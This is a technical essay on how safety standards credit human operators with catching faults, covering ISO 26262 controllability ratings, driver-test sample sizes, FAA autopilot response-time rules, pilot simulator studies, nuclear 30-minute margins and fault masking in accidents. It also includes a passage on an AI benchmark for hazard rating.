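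ISO assigns ASIL D to three of the malfunctions in the guideline: the car steers itself, the car stops responding to the steering wheel, or the steering wheel jams. Loss of the artificial resistance in the steering wheel is rated at least ASIL B. The guideline combines failure patterns with driving manoeuvres, sets controllability thresholds, and relates drivers' subjective ratings to measurements of the car's motion. It distinguishes a "normal driver", who has no special skills, from an "expert driver", who can conduct the tests and assess controllability.

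The safety argument still relies on the driver when a hazard is rated ASIL D. If a fault could make the car steer itself, ISO requires the manufacturer to mitigate it well enough that the driver can keep the car in its lane. A second channel needs a moment to detect the fault and take over, and until then the driver has to correct the fault's effects. The driver still has far less to do than in the car with the single torque sensor, because the disturbance is short.

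ISO also reports that when the steering stops responding, drivers tend to turn the wheel further instead of braking at once, so they may stop the car late. If all control of the car's direction is lost and automatic braking still works, the guideline therefore calls for the car to brake itself to a standstill instead of relying on the driver to brake promptly.

### How many drivers a test needs

Even if all 20 drivers in a steering-fault test keep the car in its lane, the result is not enough evidence for C2, which requires that 90% of drivers can control the fault.

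If a share *p* of all drivers can control the fault, the chance that *n* randomly chosen drivers all succeed is *pⁿ*. To be 95% confident that the true share is at least *p*, the test has to be one that a car with exactly that share would pass no more than 5% of the time:

pⁿ ≤ 0.05

If all 20 drivers in a test keep control, the share of all drivers who would do so could still be as low as 0.05^(1/20), or about 86%, at 95% confidence, so about one driver in seven might lose control. To show the 90% needed for C2 at the same confidence, the manufacturer must test 29 drivers without a failure, because 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047. To show the 99% needed for C1, it must test 299, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05.

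| Drivers tested, all successful | Share of drivers who can cope, at 95% confidence | Class supported |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | At least 86% | C3 |
| 29 | At least 90% | C2 |
| 299 | At least 99% | C1 |

If one driver fails to control the fault, the manufacturer would need 46 drivers for C2 and 473 for C1. Even if 95% of drivers can control the fault, a test with 29 drivers has only a 23% chance of ending without a failure. To pass reliably, a manufacturer therefore needs a design in which well over 90% of drivers can control the fault.

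Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) make the same point about driverless cars in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*. They propose rating how reliably such a car can hand over to its own backup systems, and they argue that a success rate alone is not statistically defensible. They say the rating should depend on the lower end of the confidence interval, and the analyst should report the sample size, the conditions and what counted as a failure. The same argument applies to human drivers, where it would stop a manufacturer from claiming C2 on the basis of 20 successes.

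Each of these numbers applies to one fault in one situation. Becker and colleagues assessed lane centring in 48 situations, and testing each to the C1 standard would take 14,352 first-time drives. No manufacturer will do that for every hazard, so most controllability ratings have to be based on judgement.

### Ratings by judgement

The standard gives analysts examples of driving situations and the reactions that would avoid harm. *Agonising Over ASILS* (2018) criticises it for being less clear about how to build the evidence for a chosen rating. SAE's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2018) offers a method and worked results for systems that control the motion of passenger cars, which should help different companies rate the same hazard in the same way. However, they could still agree on an inaccurate rating if their engineers are all too optimistic about drivers.

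A benchmark of AI language models in *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how difficult the judgement is. It uses 3,000 cases from industrial hazard analyses, all about cars that produce drive force when they should not. Certified safety engineers had rated the cases in workshops. Two more engineers reviewed each case and agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior engineer settled the rest. Wu and colleagues asked nine models, including GPT-5.5, to describe the hazards and assign the ratings.

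The models were good at naming the people at risk but poor at rating the hazards. Their best scores were 0.514 for severity, 0.318 for exposure and 0.216 for controllability, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives every class equal weight. A crude rule did better on controllability than 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. The rule assigned C2 if the car had no driver or the other road user was too close, and C0 otherwise.

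In one case, a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user is crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that is slowing down from 40 km/h. The engineers rated controllability C1, which gave ASIL B, while the model rated it C3, which gave ASIL D. At 40 km/h a car takes about three seconds to cover 33 metres, so the engineers' view that most drivers could still avoid a collision is plausible. According to Wu and colleagues, the model seems to have based its controllability rating mainly on how bad the collision would be, which belongs in the severity rating.

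That mistake would only have made the car more expensive, but the models also made dangerous ones. When Wu and colleagues gave them only worked examples, the models assigned no ASIL to 14.9% of the hazards that the engineers had rated A, B or C. When the models were also asked to write out their reasoning first, the figure rose to 41%, and all nine got worse at rating controllability.

The benchmark measures how closely a model agrees with engineers' judgments about drivers, and no one tested whether 99 out of 100 drivers would stop for the pedestrian. The 90% agreement between reviewers covers every kind of annotation, and the reviewers were checking existing ratings, which makes agreement easier. If the workshops all misjudged drivers in the same direction, a model that matched their ratings perfectly would repeat the error.

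### The attentive driver

The main objection to controllability concerns the kind of driver the analyst assumes. Shinde and colleagues write that the class definitions "presuppose an attentive driver". In *A Framework for Analysing Driver Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Shaikh and Krishnan (2013) object that ISO 26262 does not explicitly describe the role of the human user, and that most research on the standard covers only the reliability of the electronics. They cite a study of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. Up to a third of drivers in the study had at some point forgotten whether the system was on.

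*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* explains that the standard's controllability rating assumes an average driver in suitable condition with standard training. Some such assumption is necessary. If analysts had to assume a driver who was drunk or asleep, almost every fault at speed would be rated C3, and the rating would no longer distinguish a gentle pull on the wheel from a violent one. The assumption is also fairly realistic for a car without automated steering, since drivers who let their attention wander for long will leave the road even without a fault.

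The reply is much weaker when the function takes over the driving. Suppose 99.5% of attentive drivers can control a fault, but only half of inattentive ones can. The fault is rated C1 only if no more than about one driver in 100 is inattentive when it happens. If one in ten is inattentive, the share who can control the fault falls to about 94.6% and the rating becomes C2. If one in five is inattentive, the share falls below 90% and the rating becomes C3, which raises an S3, E4 hazard from ASIL B to ASIL D.

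Becker and colleagues addressed this problem directly in their study of lane centring, which steers continuously to keep the car on course within its lane. At Level 1 of the usual five-level scale of automation, the car either steers or controls its speed. At Level 2 it does both while the driver watches the road. From Level 3 upwards the driver no longer has to watch, but at Level 3 must take over when asked.

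Owners' manuals tell Level 2 drivers to pay attention, but the analysts knew of several reports that some did not. They therefore treated the disengaged driver as foreseeable misuse and assessed Level 2 twice, once for cars whose design ensures that the driver stays engaged and once for cars whose design does not:

| Hazard | Level 1, and Level 2 with an engaged driver | Level 2 with a disengaged driver, and Levels 3 to 5 |
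|---|---|---|
| Too little steering, so the car leaves its lane | B | D |
| Too much steering, so the car leaves its lane | D | D |
| Unexpected loss of lane centring | B | D |
| Faulty handover between car and driver | B | D (at Levels 4 and 5, only if a person can take over) |
| Lane centring interferes with other systems | B | D |

The first line shows how much the analysis depends on attention. The analysts rated the hazard S3, E4 and C3 for a disengaged driver on a fast road. If severity and exposure stay the same for an engaged driver, an ASIL B rating requires C1. The analysts were in effect assuming that at least 99% of engaged drivers would notice the car drifting and steer it back. They gave disengaged drivers almost no credit. Too much steering was ASIL D even with an engaged driver, so the analysts did not give attention enough credit to lower the level when the car actively steered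 out of its lane.

The study cites mixed evidence on reaction times. In an experiment with lane departure warnings, disengaged drivers began to steer about 700 milliseconds after a sound or vibration, and the car went at most about a metre over the line. Other studies suggest that a driver needs about ten seconds to return their attention to the road. At 130 km/h, a car covers 25 metres in 700 milliseconds and 360 metres in ten seconds. The 700 milliseconds are also measured from a warning, which a lane-centring system with a single camera could not give if the camera's reading were false.

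ISO drew the boundary differently in its steer-by-wire guideline. The requirements apply to manual driving with the driver holding the wheel, and a note states that "misuse of hands-free driving is not considered". This is defensible because the guideline excludes automated steering functions. But a manufacturer who later adds lane centring to the same car cannot reuse the controllability results, because the drivers in those tests had their hands on the wheel.

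Losing the credit for a driver who monitors the car is expensive. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) explains that parts from older models then inherit stricter requirements than their designers planned for, so the manufacturer has to analyse them again. This gives car makers a strong reason to keep the driver engaged, or at least to argue that the driver is. Cameras and steering-wheel sensors that check for attention can support that argument, but they also introduce faults. Becker and colleagues found 23 potential faults in the driver-awareness sensors alone. If such a sensor wrongly reports that the driver is attentive, the car keeps steering with hardware that may meet only ASIL B for most of these hazards. If it correctly reports that the driver is inattentive and lane centring switches off, nobody may be steering.

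## Whether there is enough time: actuator speed, authority and reaction time

An operator can notice a fault and still be too late to correct it. Of the five premises behind the detection assumption, the one about time is the easiest to check by calculation, because engineers can measure how fast a motor turns and how quickly an aircraft responds. The operator can prevent harm only if:

recognition time + reaction time + recovery time < time until the fault is unrecoverable

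Recognition time runs from the start of the fault's effect until the operator realises that something is wrong. Reaction time runs from that moment until she begins to correct it. Recovery time is how long the correction takes to work, including any time she spends trying the wrong switches.

### How much time the machine allows

The right-hand side depends on the speed of the actuator, its authority and the response of the vehicle. For a fault that drives an actuator steadily in one direction, a rough formula is:

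time available = critical travel ÷ actuator speed + response time

Critical travel is the smallest movement that would lead to an accident if the actuator stayed there. Response time is how long the vehicle then takes to reach the point where nobody can prevent the accident. The formula applies only if the actuator has enough authority to reach the critical travel, because otherwise there is no deadline for intervening.

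Suppose the invented trim system makes an unwanted stabiliser movement just after take-off. If the movement is less than 2 degrees, the aircraft settles into a slower, steeper climb. If it is more, the aircraft eventually stalls, and it becomes unrecoverable 4 seconds after the movement passes 2 degrees. The motor turns the stabiliser at 0.4 degrees per second and can move it up to 6 degrees.

An alert pilot needs 5 seconds to recognise the fault, 3 to react, and 3 to push the column forward and switch the motor off, for a total of 11 seconds. A pilot reading a chart needs 11 seconds to recognise the fault, which brings the total to 17.

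| Design | Time available | Alert pilot (11 s) | Pilot reading a chart (17 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4° per second, authority 6° | 9 s | 2 s too late | 8 s too late |
| 0.2° per second, authority 6° | 14 s | 3 s to spare | 3 s too late |
| 0.2° per second, authority 1.5° | No deadline | Safe | Safe |

Halving the motor's speed saves the alert pilot, although it does not double the time available, because the aircraft responds as quickly as before. MCAS on the 737 MAX moved the stabiliser at about 0.27 degrees per second, which is between the original and halved speeds. Capping the authority at 1.5 degrees saves both pilots, and would also save one who never looked up. A cap of 3 degrees would help very little, because the motor would pass 2 degrees before reaching the cap.

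The result in the middle row may not hold, because a slower motor disturbs the aircraft more gently, which makes the fault harder to notice. If the alert pilot needs 9 seconds to recognise the fault instead of 5, her total rises to 15 seconds and she is a second too late again.

### The three-second rule

The US autopilot regulation sets no figure for the pilot's response time, but the FAA's guidance does. For most of a flight, the figure is three seconds, counted from when the pilot notices the autopilot fault, so it does not include the time taken to notice it.

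According to the FAA's *Automatic Pilot Systems Approval* (1965), test crews on earlier airliners had waited three seconds after the aircraft responded to a fault, measuring that response with an accelerometer or similar instrument. The FAA objected that pilots in normal service have no such instrument and learn of a malfunction when the aircraft leaves its intended path, the controls move abnormally or a reliable warning goes off. The agency kept the three seconds but started them when the pilot recognized the fault. This made the test harder to pass, because the aircraft had to withstand the fault until the pilot recognized it and for three seconds afterward.

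In the 1965 test, engineers feed the autopilot a signal equivalent to its worst single failure, including a failure of automatic trim. In a climb, cruise or descent, the pilot waits three seconds after noticing the fault before recovering. The aircraft must stay within its structural and speed limits, and the load on the people on board must stay between 0 g (weightlessness) and 2 g (twice their normal weight). The wait is one second in turns and on approach, and there is no wait close to the runway. In the approach tests, the pilot may know the purpose of the flight but must not be told when the fault will occur.

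The FAA considered these delays reasonable partly because operating procedures required at least one pilot to monitor the aircraft and the autopilot at all times, so the delays already assume an attentive crew.

The FAA's *Automatic Pilot System Approval*, which replaced the 1965 circular in July 1968, kept the delays and relaxed the load limits. It allowed loads outside the range of 0 to 2 g if analysis and flight measurements showed that the structure could withstand them.

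European authorities adopted the same delays in *Automatic-pilot System (Acceptable Means of Compliance)*, known as ACJ 25.1329. A test pilot who is waiting for a fault will recognise it sooner than an airline pilot on an ordinary day, so under the European text the delay starts at the point where "a pilot in service operation" would recognise the need to act. The British version adds that this point must be at least one second after the failure.

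The FAA now has a similar minimum. Under its 2014 guidance, AC 25.1329-1C, manufacturers should normally assume that a pilot takes at least one second to recognize a hardover, and they have to justify any shorter time. Movement of the column or wheel alone no longer counts as sufficient warning, although abnormal control movements were among the signs listed in 1965.

| Guidance | When the delay starts | Climb, cruise, descent | Turns | Approach | Just before landing |
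|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice before 1965 | Measured response of the aircraft | 3 s | Not specified | 1 s | Not specified |
| FAA, 1965 and 1968 | Pilot becomes aware | 3 s | 1 s | 1 s | None |
| ACJ 25.1329 | A pilot in service would become aware (in Britain, at least 1 s after the failure) | 3 s | 1 s | 1 s | None |
| FAA, 2014 | Pilot recognises the fault (for a hardover, normally at least 1 s) | 3 s | 1 s | 1 s | None below about 80 feet |

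Slowovers have no standard recognition time. Instead, the manufacturer and the FAA agree on a sign the pilot can be expected to notice, such as the altitude alert in cruise or a certain deviation on the approach display. The FAA acknowledges that a slow sideways departure in cruise may go unnoticed for a significant time unless the aircraft has an excessive-bank alert.

The choice of recognition time can decide whether a design passes, even when the three-second rule is applied correctly. With the original trim motor, which runs at 0.4 degrees per second, the pilot has 9 seconds to recognize the fault and respond. If recognition takes the minimum of one second, the pilot needs 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 seconds, and the design passes. If it takes the 5 seconds assumed for the alert pilot, the total is 5 + 3 + 3 = 11 seconds, and the design fails.

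Near the ground, a manufacturer can also satisfy the inequality by restricting the function. In the 1965 procedure, engineers record how far the aircraft drops below its approach path after a fault. They then find the lowest height at which its path still clears a line that starts 15 feet above the runway threshold and rises one foot in every 29. Pilots may not use the autopilot below that height. A similar restriction would keep the invented trim switched off until the aircraft had enough height and speed to survive a late response.

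The origin of the three-second delay is unclear. In a 1983 article on autopilot litigation, Cooling and Herbers found no studies to support either the three-second or one-second delay. FAA staff later suggested that the data came from airline pilots tested at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in the 1960s. The FAA was already describing three seconds as past practice in October 1965, so any such study would have to date from the first half of the decade.

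### Autopilot faults in a simulator

Guidance for light aircraft gave the pilot three seconds to act after detecting a fault. Testers usually allowed one second for detecting an obvious fault, so the pilot had to act within four seconds of its start. In *Automation in General Aviation*, Beringer and Harris (1997) of the FAA's Civil Aeromedical Institute compared this delay with the behaviour of ordinary private and professional pilots in a simulator of a Piper Malibu, a single-engined light aircraft.

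Their first study had 29 participants aged 24 to 72, and the second had 24 aged 20 to 57, some of whom had taken part in the first study nine months earlier. All were qualified to fly on instruments. The experimenters told them the research was about the use of autopilots in routine flying. After half an hour of familiarisation, each pilot flew a route near Oklahoma City between layers of cloud, talked to air traffic control and used the autopilot as much as possible. Four malfunctions occurred during the flight, spaced 13 to 15 minutes apart in the first study.

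For faults that rotated the aircraft at a steady rate, the results were:

| Fault | Rate of rotation | Average response time | Rotation in that time if nobody opposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll motor runs to its stop | 12–15° per second | 3.2 s | 38–48° |
| Autopilot commands too much roll | 6° per second | 5.9 s | About 35° |
| Faulty roll sensor | 1° per second | 11.7 s | About 12° |
| Faulty pitch sensor | 0.2° per second | 17.7 s | About 3.5° |

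The time for the roll motor is the average time to first response for all 24 pilots in the second study. The other times come from the first study and include only pilots who switched the autopilot off without trying anything else, so they make the whole group look faster than it was.

The pattern is still useful to a designer because, for these four faults, slowing the machine down gave pilots more extra time than they lost by noticing the fault later. The slowest fault was at least 60 times slower than the fastest, but pilots took less than six times as long to respond to it, so the aircraft rotated much less before they acted.

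Pilots' responses to the violent roll fault give the rule some support. Half the pilots responded within 3.1 seconds of the failure and 90% within 4.5 seconds. Rolling at 15 degrees per second, an unattended aircraft would reach 60 degrees of bank, the certification limit, in four seconds. All 24 pilots recovered, and the average maximum bank was 38 degrees, because most pilots turned the control wheel against the roll before or while they disconnected the autopilot.

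All 24 pilots also recovered from a slow drift of the pitch sensor and from a failure of the attitude indicator, the instrument that shows whether the wings are level. When the indicator failed, the autopilot followed its false reading and banked the aircraft. Pilots needed an average of 49 seconds to recognise the general problem, and one needed more than four minutes. A faint horizon between the clouds helped them level the wings, usually well before they worked out what had failed.

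The runaway trim was far more dangerous. In the first study the trim ran nose-up, and pilots kept the aircraft within its limits. In the second it ran nose-down, and 13 of the 24 pilots failed to recover. The experimenters stopped the simulator when the aircraft exceeded its speed limit or was still descending fast within 100 feet of the ground. Seven of the 13 were climbing when the trim ran away, and six were on approach.

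Most of these pilots did not respond especially late. Half had acted within 6.1 seconds, and three-quarters within 10. But the usual first action, pressing the autopilot disconnect switch on the control wheel, interrupted the trim motor only while the pilot held the switch down. To stop the runaway permanently, the pilot had to pull the trim's circuit breaker. The median time to do so was 16.1 seconds, and the longest was 160. On one unsuccessful approach, the simulator stopped about 18 seconds after the fault began.

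Recovery time was therefore the largest part of the total time. The three-second rule covers only reaction time, and the test for light aircraft assumes that the pilot will respond by disconnecting the autopilot, which was not enough for this fault.

Adding a warning tone made no visible difference to whether pilots recovered from the runaway trim. All the pilots had a warning light, and half also had a steady tone. Seven pilots with the tone failed to recover, compared with six without it. Groups of about 12 are too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and because of the light, no pilot faced the fault without an alert. In the first study, where everyone had the tone, two pilots never heard it. Beringer and Harris suspected high-frequency hearing loss, which is common among older pilots.

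Reaction time also depended partly on what pilots chose to do. When the autopilot commanded too much roll in the first study, ten pilots fought it or steered through it instead of disconnecting it at once, and they took an average of 26 seconds to disconnect. Some said their policy was to fly through a fault while diagnosing it. An owner may have a reason to let a mild fault continue, because a good description saves the repair shop time. Experience did not reliably make pilots faster either. Four of the five FAA pilots overrode the autopilot during the slow roll fault and so took longer than those who disconnected it immediately.

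The figure of 13 in 24 may not apply directly to airliners. Most of the pilots in the second study had not used a real autopilot for six months, their last autopilot training was typically three years old, and they flew alone. The real version of the simulated autopilot disconnects itself when the trim runs away, but the experimenters removed this protection to represent systems that lack it. The simulator did not move, so pilots could not feel a roll begin. On the other hand, the pilots had already had two autopilot faults in half an hour, so they were probably watching for a third.

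With 24 pilots, the true failure rate for this fault and this population could be from about a third to three-quarters. The single-sensor trim described earlier would need a pilot failure rate of one in 10,000 to meet the limit for catastrophic failure conditions. Even if airline crews failed a thousand times less often than Beringer and Harris's pilots, their failure rate would still be too high.

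After the first study, Beringer and Harris recommended lengthening the delay to accommodate at least 75% of general-aviation pilots. This is a modest standard by comparison with cars, where a manufacturer would have to rate a steering fault C3, the worst class of controllability, if a quarter of drivers could not control it. After the second study, they recommended longer delays for subtle faults, compulsory training in responding to autopilot failures, and wider use of autopilots that announce a failure or shut themselves off.

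### Time margins in nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators also compare the time operators need with the time available, but they want proof that the time needed is comfortably shorter. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Human Factors Engineering* (2016) asks plant owners to calculate the time available from the plant's physical behaviour and the time needed from an analysis of the operators' task. The time needed has to include diagnosis, communication, walking to equipment and using the written procedures, with only the minimum crew on duty.

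The margin is the difference between the time available and the time operators need to act, and the plant owner must justify it. One acceptable margin is the longest time operators would need to recover from any single credible mistake. If the margin is limited, for example under 30 minutes, NRC staff examine the case more closely. The owner should confirm the time estimates independently, preferably by more than one method, and then test them with operators working on the complete system. Monitoring continues after approval because training can lapse and staff can change.

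The invented trim does badly by this standard. With the slower motor, the alert pilot has three seconds to spare. But a pilot could plausibly disconnect the autopilot and assume that the trim had stopped too. In Beringer and Harris's first study, pilots took an average of about 23 seconds to get from their first action to the circuit breaker. If this trim had a similar breaker, a pilot who made that mistake would need about 34 seconds in total but would have only 14.

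Plant owners can sometimes give operators more time by having an alarm sound earlier. The NRC describes a plant where the crew had to complete more than ten manual actions to keep emergency cooling water flowing to the reactor after a tank ran low. The designers set the low-level alarm to sound while enough water remained to give the operators a certain amount of time. Setting it to sound at a higher water level would give them more. When a function relies on a single sensor and that sensor gives a false reading, no alarm sounds, so the designers have no alarm setting to adjust.

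Timing criteria also help designers decide which actions to assign to people. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (ANSI/ANS-58.8, 1984) set minimum times for an operator's response. If an action was needed sooner, designers had to provide automatic protection or change the system. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, a conference paper from General Electric, describes the standard's requirements as simple rules with conservative margins, for use early in a design.

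The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers how to validate time limits and track them in an operating plant. The NRC accepts the standard's method of breaking a task into parts but cautions that its time intervals came from analogue control rooms and may not apply to digital ones.

The best-known convention is the 30-minute rule. In *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation tells its inspectors that safety systems should start automatically for faults that develop in less than about 30 minutes. Nobody should have to intervene within that time for design-basis faults, which are the faults a plant's safety systems must be able to handle.

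The 30 minutes begin when the control room receives an indication that a safety system is needed. They include the time for operators to notice the indication, diagnose the problem and plan a response. European reactor regulators start the period at the event, so operators have slightly less time if the indication comes late. In aviation, by contrast, the three seconds begin after the pilot has noticed the fault.

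The 30 minutes is a design principle, and ONR acknowledges that it does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. It is based on the view that people make the most mistakes immediately after an event begins, when many alarms are sounding and nobody yet understands the situation. The three seconds used in aviation have an equally uncertain basis, but an error in them has worse consequences. If pilots need ten seconds, an unsafe design is accepted, whereas a nuclear plant whose operators need only ten minutes has bought automation it could have done without.

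In *Item B-17*, begun in 1978, the NRC considered requiring plants to automate more of their operators' safety actions. It assumed that trained operators fail about ten times as often in the stressful early period (once in 100 attempts) as they do later (once in 1,000), and that automatic controls fail once in 10,000. The agency estimated the cost at $72 million and closed the question in 2000 without new requirements, on the grounds that training, simulators and emergency procedures had improved.

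An airliner cannot apply a 30-minute rule to everything. A reactor can usually shut itself down and wait, but an aircraft that loses an engine on take-off needs someone to steer it within seconds. This objection is weaker for the trim system, because the aircraft can fly with the function switched off. Like a reactor, the system could be designed to shut itself off whenever a fault would leave the pilot too little time to respond, provided it had a second source to detect the fault.

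ONR also accepts human action in less than 30 minutes in some cases. A crane driver may get credit for it because he is already controlling the load, the possible faults are few and easy to recognise, and the right response is always to stop. A pilot flying by hand is also already in control, but the single-sensor trim gives her no clear signal of a fault, and she has to choose between the column, the autopilot switch and the trim cut-out.

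### Limits on the actuator

Unlike an instruction to the pilot, a limit on an actuator's speed or authority does not depend on the pilot's response. Suppose a mechanical stop prevents the trim motor from moving the stabiliser more than 1.5 degrees. If a false airspeed reading makes the computer command 6 degrees, the stabiliser still stops at 1.5, even if the pilot does not notice or diagnose the fault.

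Limiting an actuator's speed gives less complete protection than limiting its authority. The motor's gearing keeps it slow whether or not anyone is watching, but this only delays when the actuator reaches the critical travel, so someone still has to act in time. If the authority stays below the critical travel, nobody has to act to prevent the accident, although the crew will eventually want to correct the speed.

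Engineers can also limit force, as in the power-steering example. Under ACJ 25.1329, if an autopilot has no quick-disconnect button, the pilot must be able to overpower it with no more than 50 pounds of force in pitch, 30 in roll and 150 on the rudder pedals. These limits apply to brief efforts. Beringer and Harris describe a Beechcraft Bonanza whose pilot reported that he could not turn off the autopilot. He struggled with the aircraft for 45 minutes, then crashed on approach to Chapel Hill, North Carolina. Investigators found the trim fully nose-down, so he needed about 45 pounds of force to hold the aircraft level. Most pilots can pull that hard for a few seconds, but not for 45 minutes while also navigating and preparing to land.

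All these limits make the function less capable. A trim system that can move the stabiliser only 1.5 degrees may be unable to keep up as the aircraft accelerates from 180 knots to cruising speed. An autopilot with weak motors may fail to hold its course in turbulence. The FAA's 1965 and 1968 circulars recommend testing the autopilot at the weakest and strongest motor force permitted. It must control the aircraft adequately at the weakest setting, and it must not cause dangerous loads or deviations if it fails at the strongest. If no setting passes both tests, the designers need another safeguard, such as a second sensor.

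A limit can fail too. The European guidance warns about clutches and limit switches that adjust so widely that a mechanic could set them dangerously wrong. A software-only limit is protected from a bad sensor but not from an error in the same program. Designers also have to decide where to measure the limit from. If the trim may move 1.5 degrees each time it switches on, and it switches on again after the pilot has only partly corrected the first movement, the two activations can take the stabiliser past 2 degrees, which the cap was supposed to prevent.

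## Whether the fault gives a noticeable cue

To recognise a fault, the pilot needs something to see, hear or feel. The invented trim system has several possible cues. The nose rises, which is easier to notice the further and faster it moves. The trim wheel turns beside her knee. If she is holding the column, she feels the force on it change. An alert may sound, but only if a monitor can detect the fault.

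To be noticeable, a cue has to differ from what the pilot expects at that moment. The trim wheel turns many times on an ordinary flight, so the pilot will notice it only if it turns for an unusually long time or in the wrong direction.

The FAA's *Improving Flightcrew Awareness during Autopilot Operation*, a policy statement on certifying autopilots, lists the grounds on which the agency had accepted that a crew would know when an autopilot was misbehaving: training and procedures, a dedicated failure alert, and the aircraft's own cues, such as a change of attitude or engine noise. After several accidents and incidents, the FAA concluded that the aircraft's own cues alone are not enough. A single-sensor function has no alert for a false reading, so its designers have to rely on those cues and the crew's training.

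### Faults with and without movement

A fault that moves the aircraft is easier to notice than one that only stops the automation from working. In *Pilot Failure Detection Performance with Three Levels of Fault Warning Information*, Vreuls, Barnebey and colleagues (1968) had 18 airline pilots fly 39 landing approaches each in a Boeing 707-720B simulator. On many approaches the autopilot failed during the last 450 feet of the descent. In a "softover" failure, it steered the aircraft off course at a quarter of a degree per second. The aircraft drifted in a "passive" failure because the autopilot stopped controlling pitch or roll.

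| Warning equipment | Softovers missed | Passive failures missed | Average response to a softover | Average response to a passive failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning flags on the instruments only | 2 of 72 | 21 of 72 | 7.2 s | 15.7 s |
| Flags and a caution light | 2 of 72 | 16 of 72 | 6.8 s | 14.3 s |
| Flags, caution light and a panel naming the fault | 1 of 72 | 2 of 72 | 7.2 s | 8.4 s |

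With flags only, the aircraft descended an average of 146 feet before the pilot responded to a passive failure, compared with 68 feet for a softover.

The caution light came on five seconds after every autopilot failure, but it helped little. With the light, pilots missed slightly fewer passive failures but reported more failures that had not happened (four instead of two). Vreuls and colleagues suspected that the pilots were guessing. When a light indicates only that something is wrong, the pilot still has to find a fault that has no obvious effect.

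All the pilots flew without the warning equipment first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Practice cannot explain the difference between the caution light and the full panel, because half the pilots used the light first and the other half used the panel first. The simulated wind also varied with the equipment. The pilots soon realised that something would fail on every approach, so on an ordinary day pilots would probably miss more than the 29% of passive failures missed with flags only.

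### Slow faults

A slower actuator gives the pilot more time but a weaker cue. Whether this helps her depends on which cue she is using.

Suppose a trim runaway raises the nose at a steady rate, and the aircraft becomes unrecoverable when the nose is 20 degrees too high. The pilot needs six seconds to react and recover after noticing the fault. If she is watching the attitude display, she notices when the nose is 5 degrees too high. If she is looking elsewhere, she has to feel the rotation. Assume she feels it after one second if the rate is at least 2 degrees per second, and never feels it if the rate is lower.

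| Rate of rotation | Time available | Pilot watching the display | Pilot relying on feel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4° per second | 5 s | About 2 s too late | 2 s too late |
| 2° per second | 10 s | 1.5 s to spare | 3 s to spare |
| 0.5° per second | 40 s | 24 s to spare | Never notices |

For the pilot watching the display, slower is always better:

spare time = (20° − 5°) ÷ rate − 6 seconds

A pilot watching the instruments takes longer to recognize a fault that rotates the aircraft more slowly, but the time available increases by more. For a pilot relying on feel, the slowest fault is the most dangerous. Beringer and Harris found that slower faults rotated the aircraft less before pilots acted, but their pilots had reason to be watching the instruments. An analyst who wants to claim credit for a pilot detecting a slow fault therefore has to say which cue the pilot will use and, if it is a number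 on a display, show that the pilot will look at it in time.

The FAA's policy describes an airliner whose pilots could not feel it banking. It was cruising at about 31,000 feet when they saw that the inertial navigation system's failure lights had come on. They cross-checked their instruments and found the aircraft in a steep right bank. It lost nearly 10,000 feet and approached the speed of sound before they recovered. It landed safely and nobody was hurt.

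The US National Transportation Safety Board began an investigation in 1991 and found that an autopilot failure could roll an aircraft so slowly that the crew might barely perceive it. At half a degree per second, for example, an aircraft reaches 60 degrees of bank in two minutes. Without a view of the horizon, the pilots would have to watch the attitude display closely to notice. The FAA describes only what such a failure could do, so the incident is better evidence that a crew can miss a slow roll than of what caused the roll in this case.

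### Faults that the autopilot counteracts

Masking occurs when the automation or the circumstances hide a fault's cues. The automation can do this by compensating for the fault. Suppose the invented trim runs nose-up while a separate autopilot is holding the aircraft level. The autopilot lowers the elevator, the movable surface at the back of the stabiliser, to stop the nose rising. As the trim runs further, the autopilot lowers the elevator further, and the aircraft stays level. The passengers notice nothing, and the pilot's altitude and attitude displays look normal.

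The masking ends when the autopilot reaches the limit of its authority. Either the nose starts to rise because the autopilot cannot correct any further, or the autopilot disconnects and its elevator correction disappears at once. The pilot then has to control a badly out-of-trim aircraft with no warning and little time. A small authority limit would end the masking earlier, while the imbalance was still small enough for the pilot to handle.

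Ice can have the same effect. As it builds up on the aircraft, the controls gradually become less effective. A pilot flying by hand may feel the difference, but the FAA warns that with the autopilot on, she may feel nothing until the autopilot can no longer compensate and disconnects close to the stall.

In February 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747SP lost power on its outer right engine at 41,000 feet, as van den Eijkel recounts in *Pilot Detection of Masked Hazards and Failures in Manual and Automated Flight* (2023). The crew noticed the failure and tried to restart the engine. Meanwhile the autopilot steered against the uneven thrust as the aircraft slowed. When the captain switched the autopilot off, the aircraft rolled onto its back and fell 30,000 feet before the crew regained control. The investigators concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control.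 The crew knew which part had failed but not how close the aircraft was to its limits, so an alert about the engine would not have been enough.

The loss of Sriwijaya Air flight 182 in January 2021, which began with uneven engine thrust rather than a single-sensor fault, shows how masking can make a cue misleading. According to van den Eijkel's summary of the Indonesian investigation, the Boeing 737-500 was climbing through 8,100 feet after leaving Jakarta, banked about 20 degrees to the right, when the left thrust lever began to move back. The right lever stayed at climb power. The autopilot could not hold the right turn against the uneven thrust, and the aircraft rolled slowly to the left without the crew noticing.

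An alert then warned of too much bank, but it surprised the crew. The autopilot had turned the control wheel fully to the right to oppose the roll. The wheel normally shows which way the pilot or autopilot is steering, but here the aircraft was rolling left. Van den Eijkel writes that the wheel's position made the crew think the aircraft was banking too far to the right. The pilot steered left, which made the roll worse, and everyone on board died in the dive that followed. This account of what the pilots thought is an inference, but it fits what they did.

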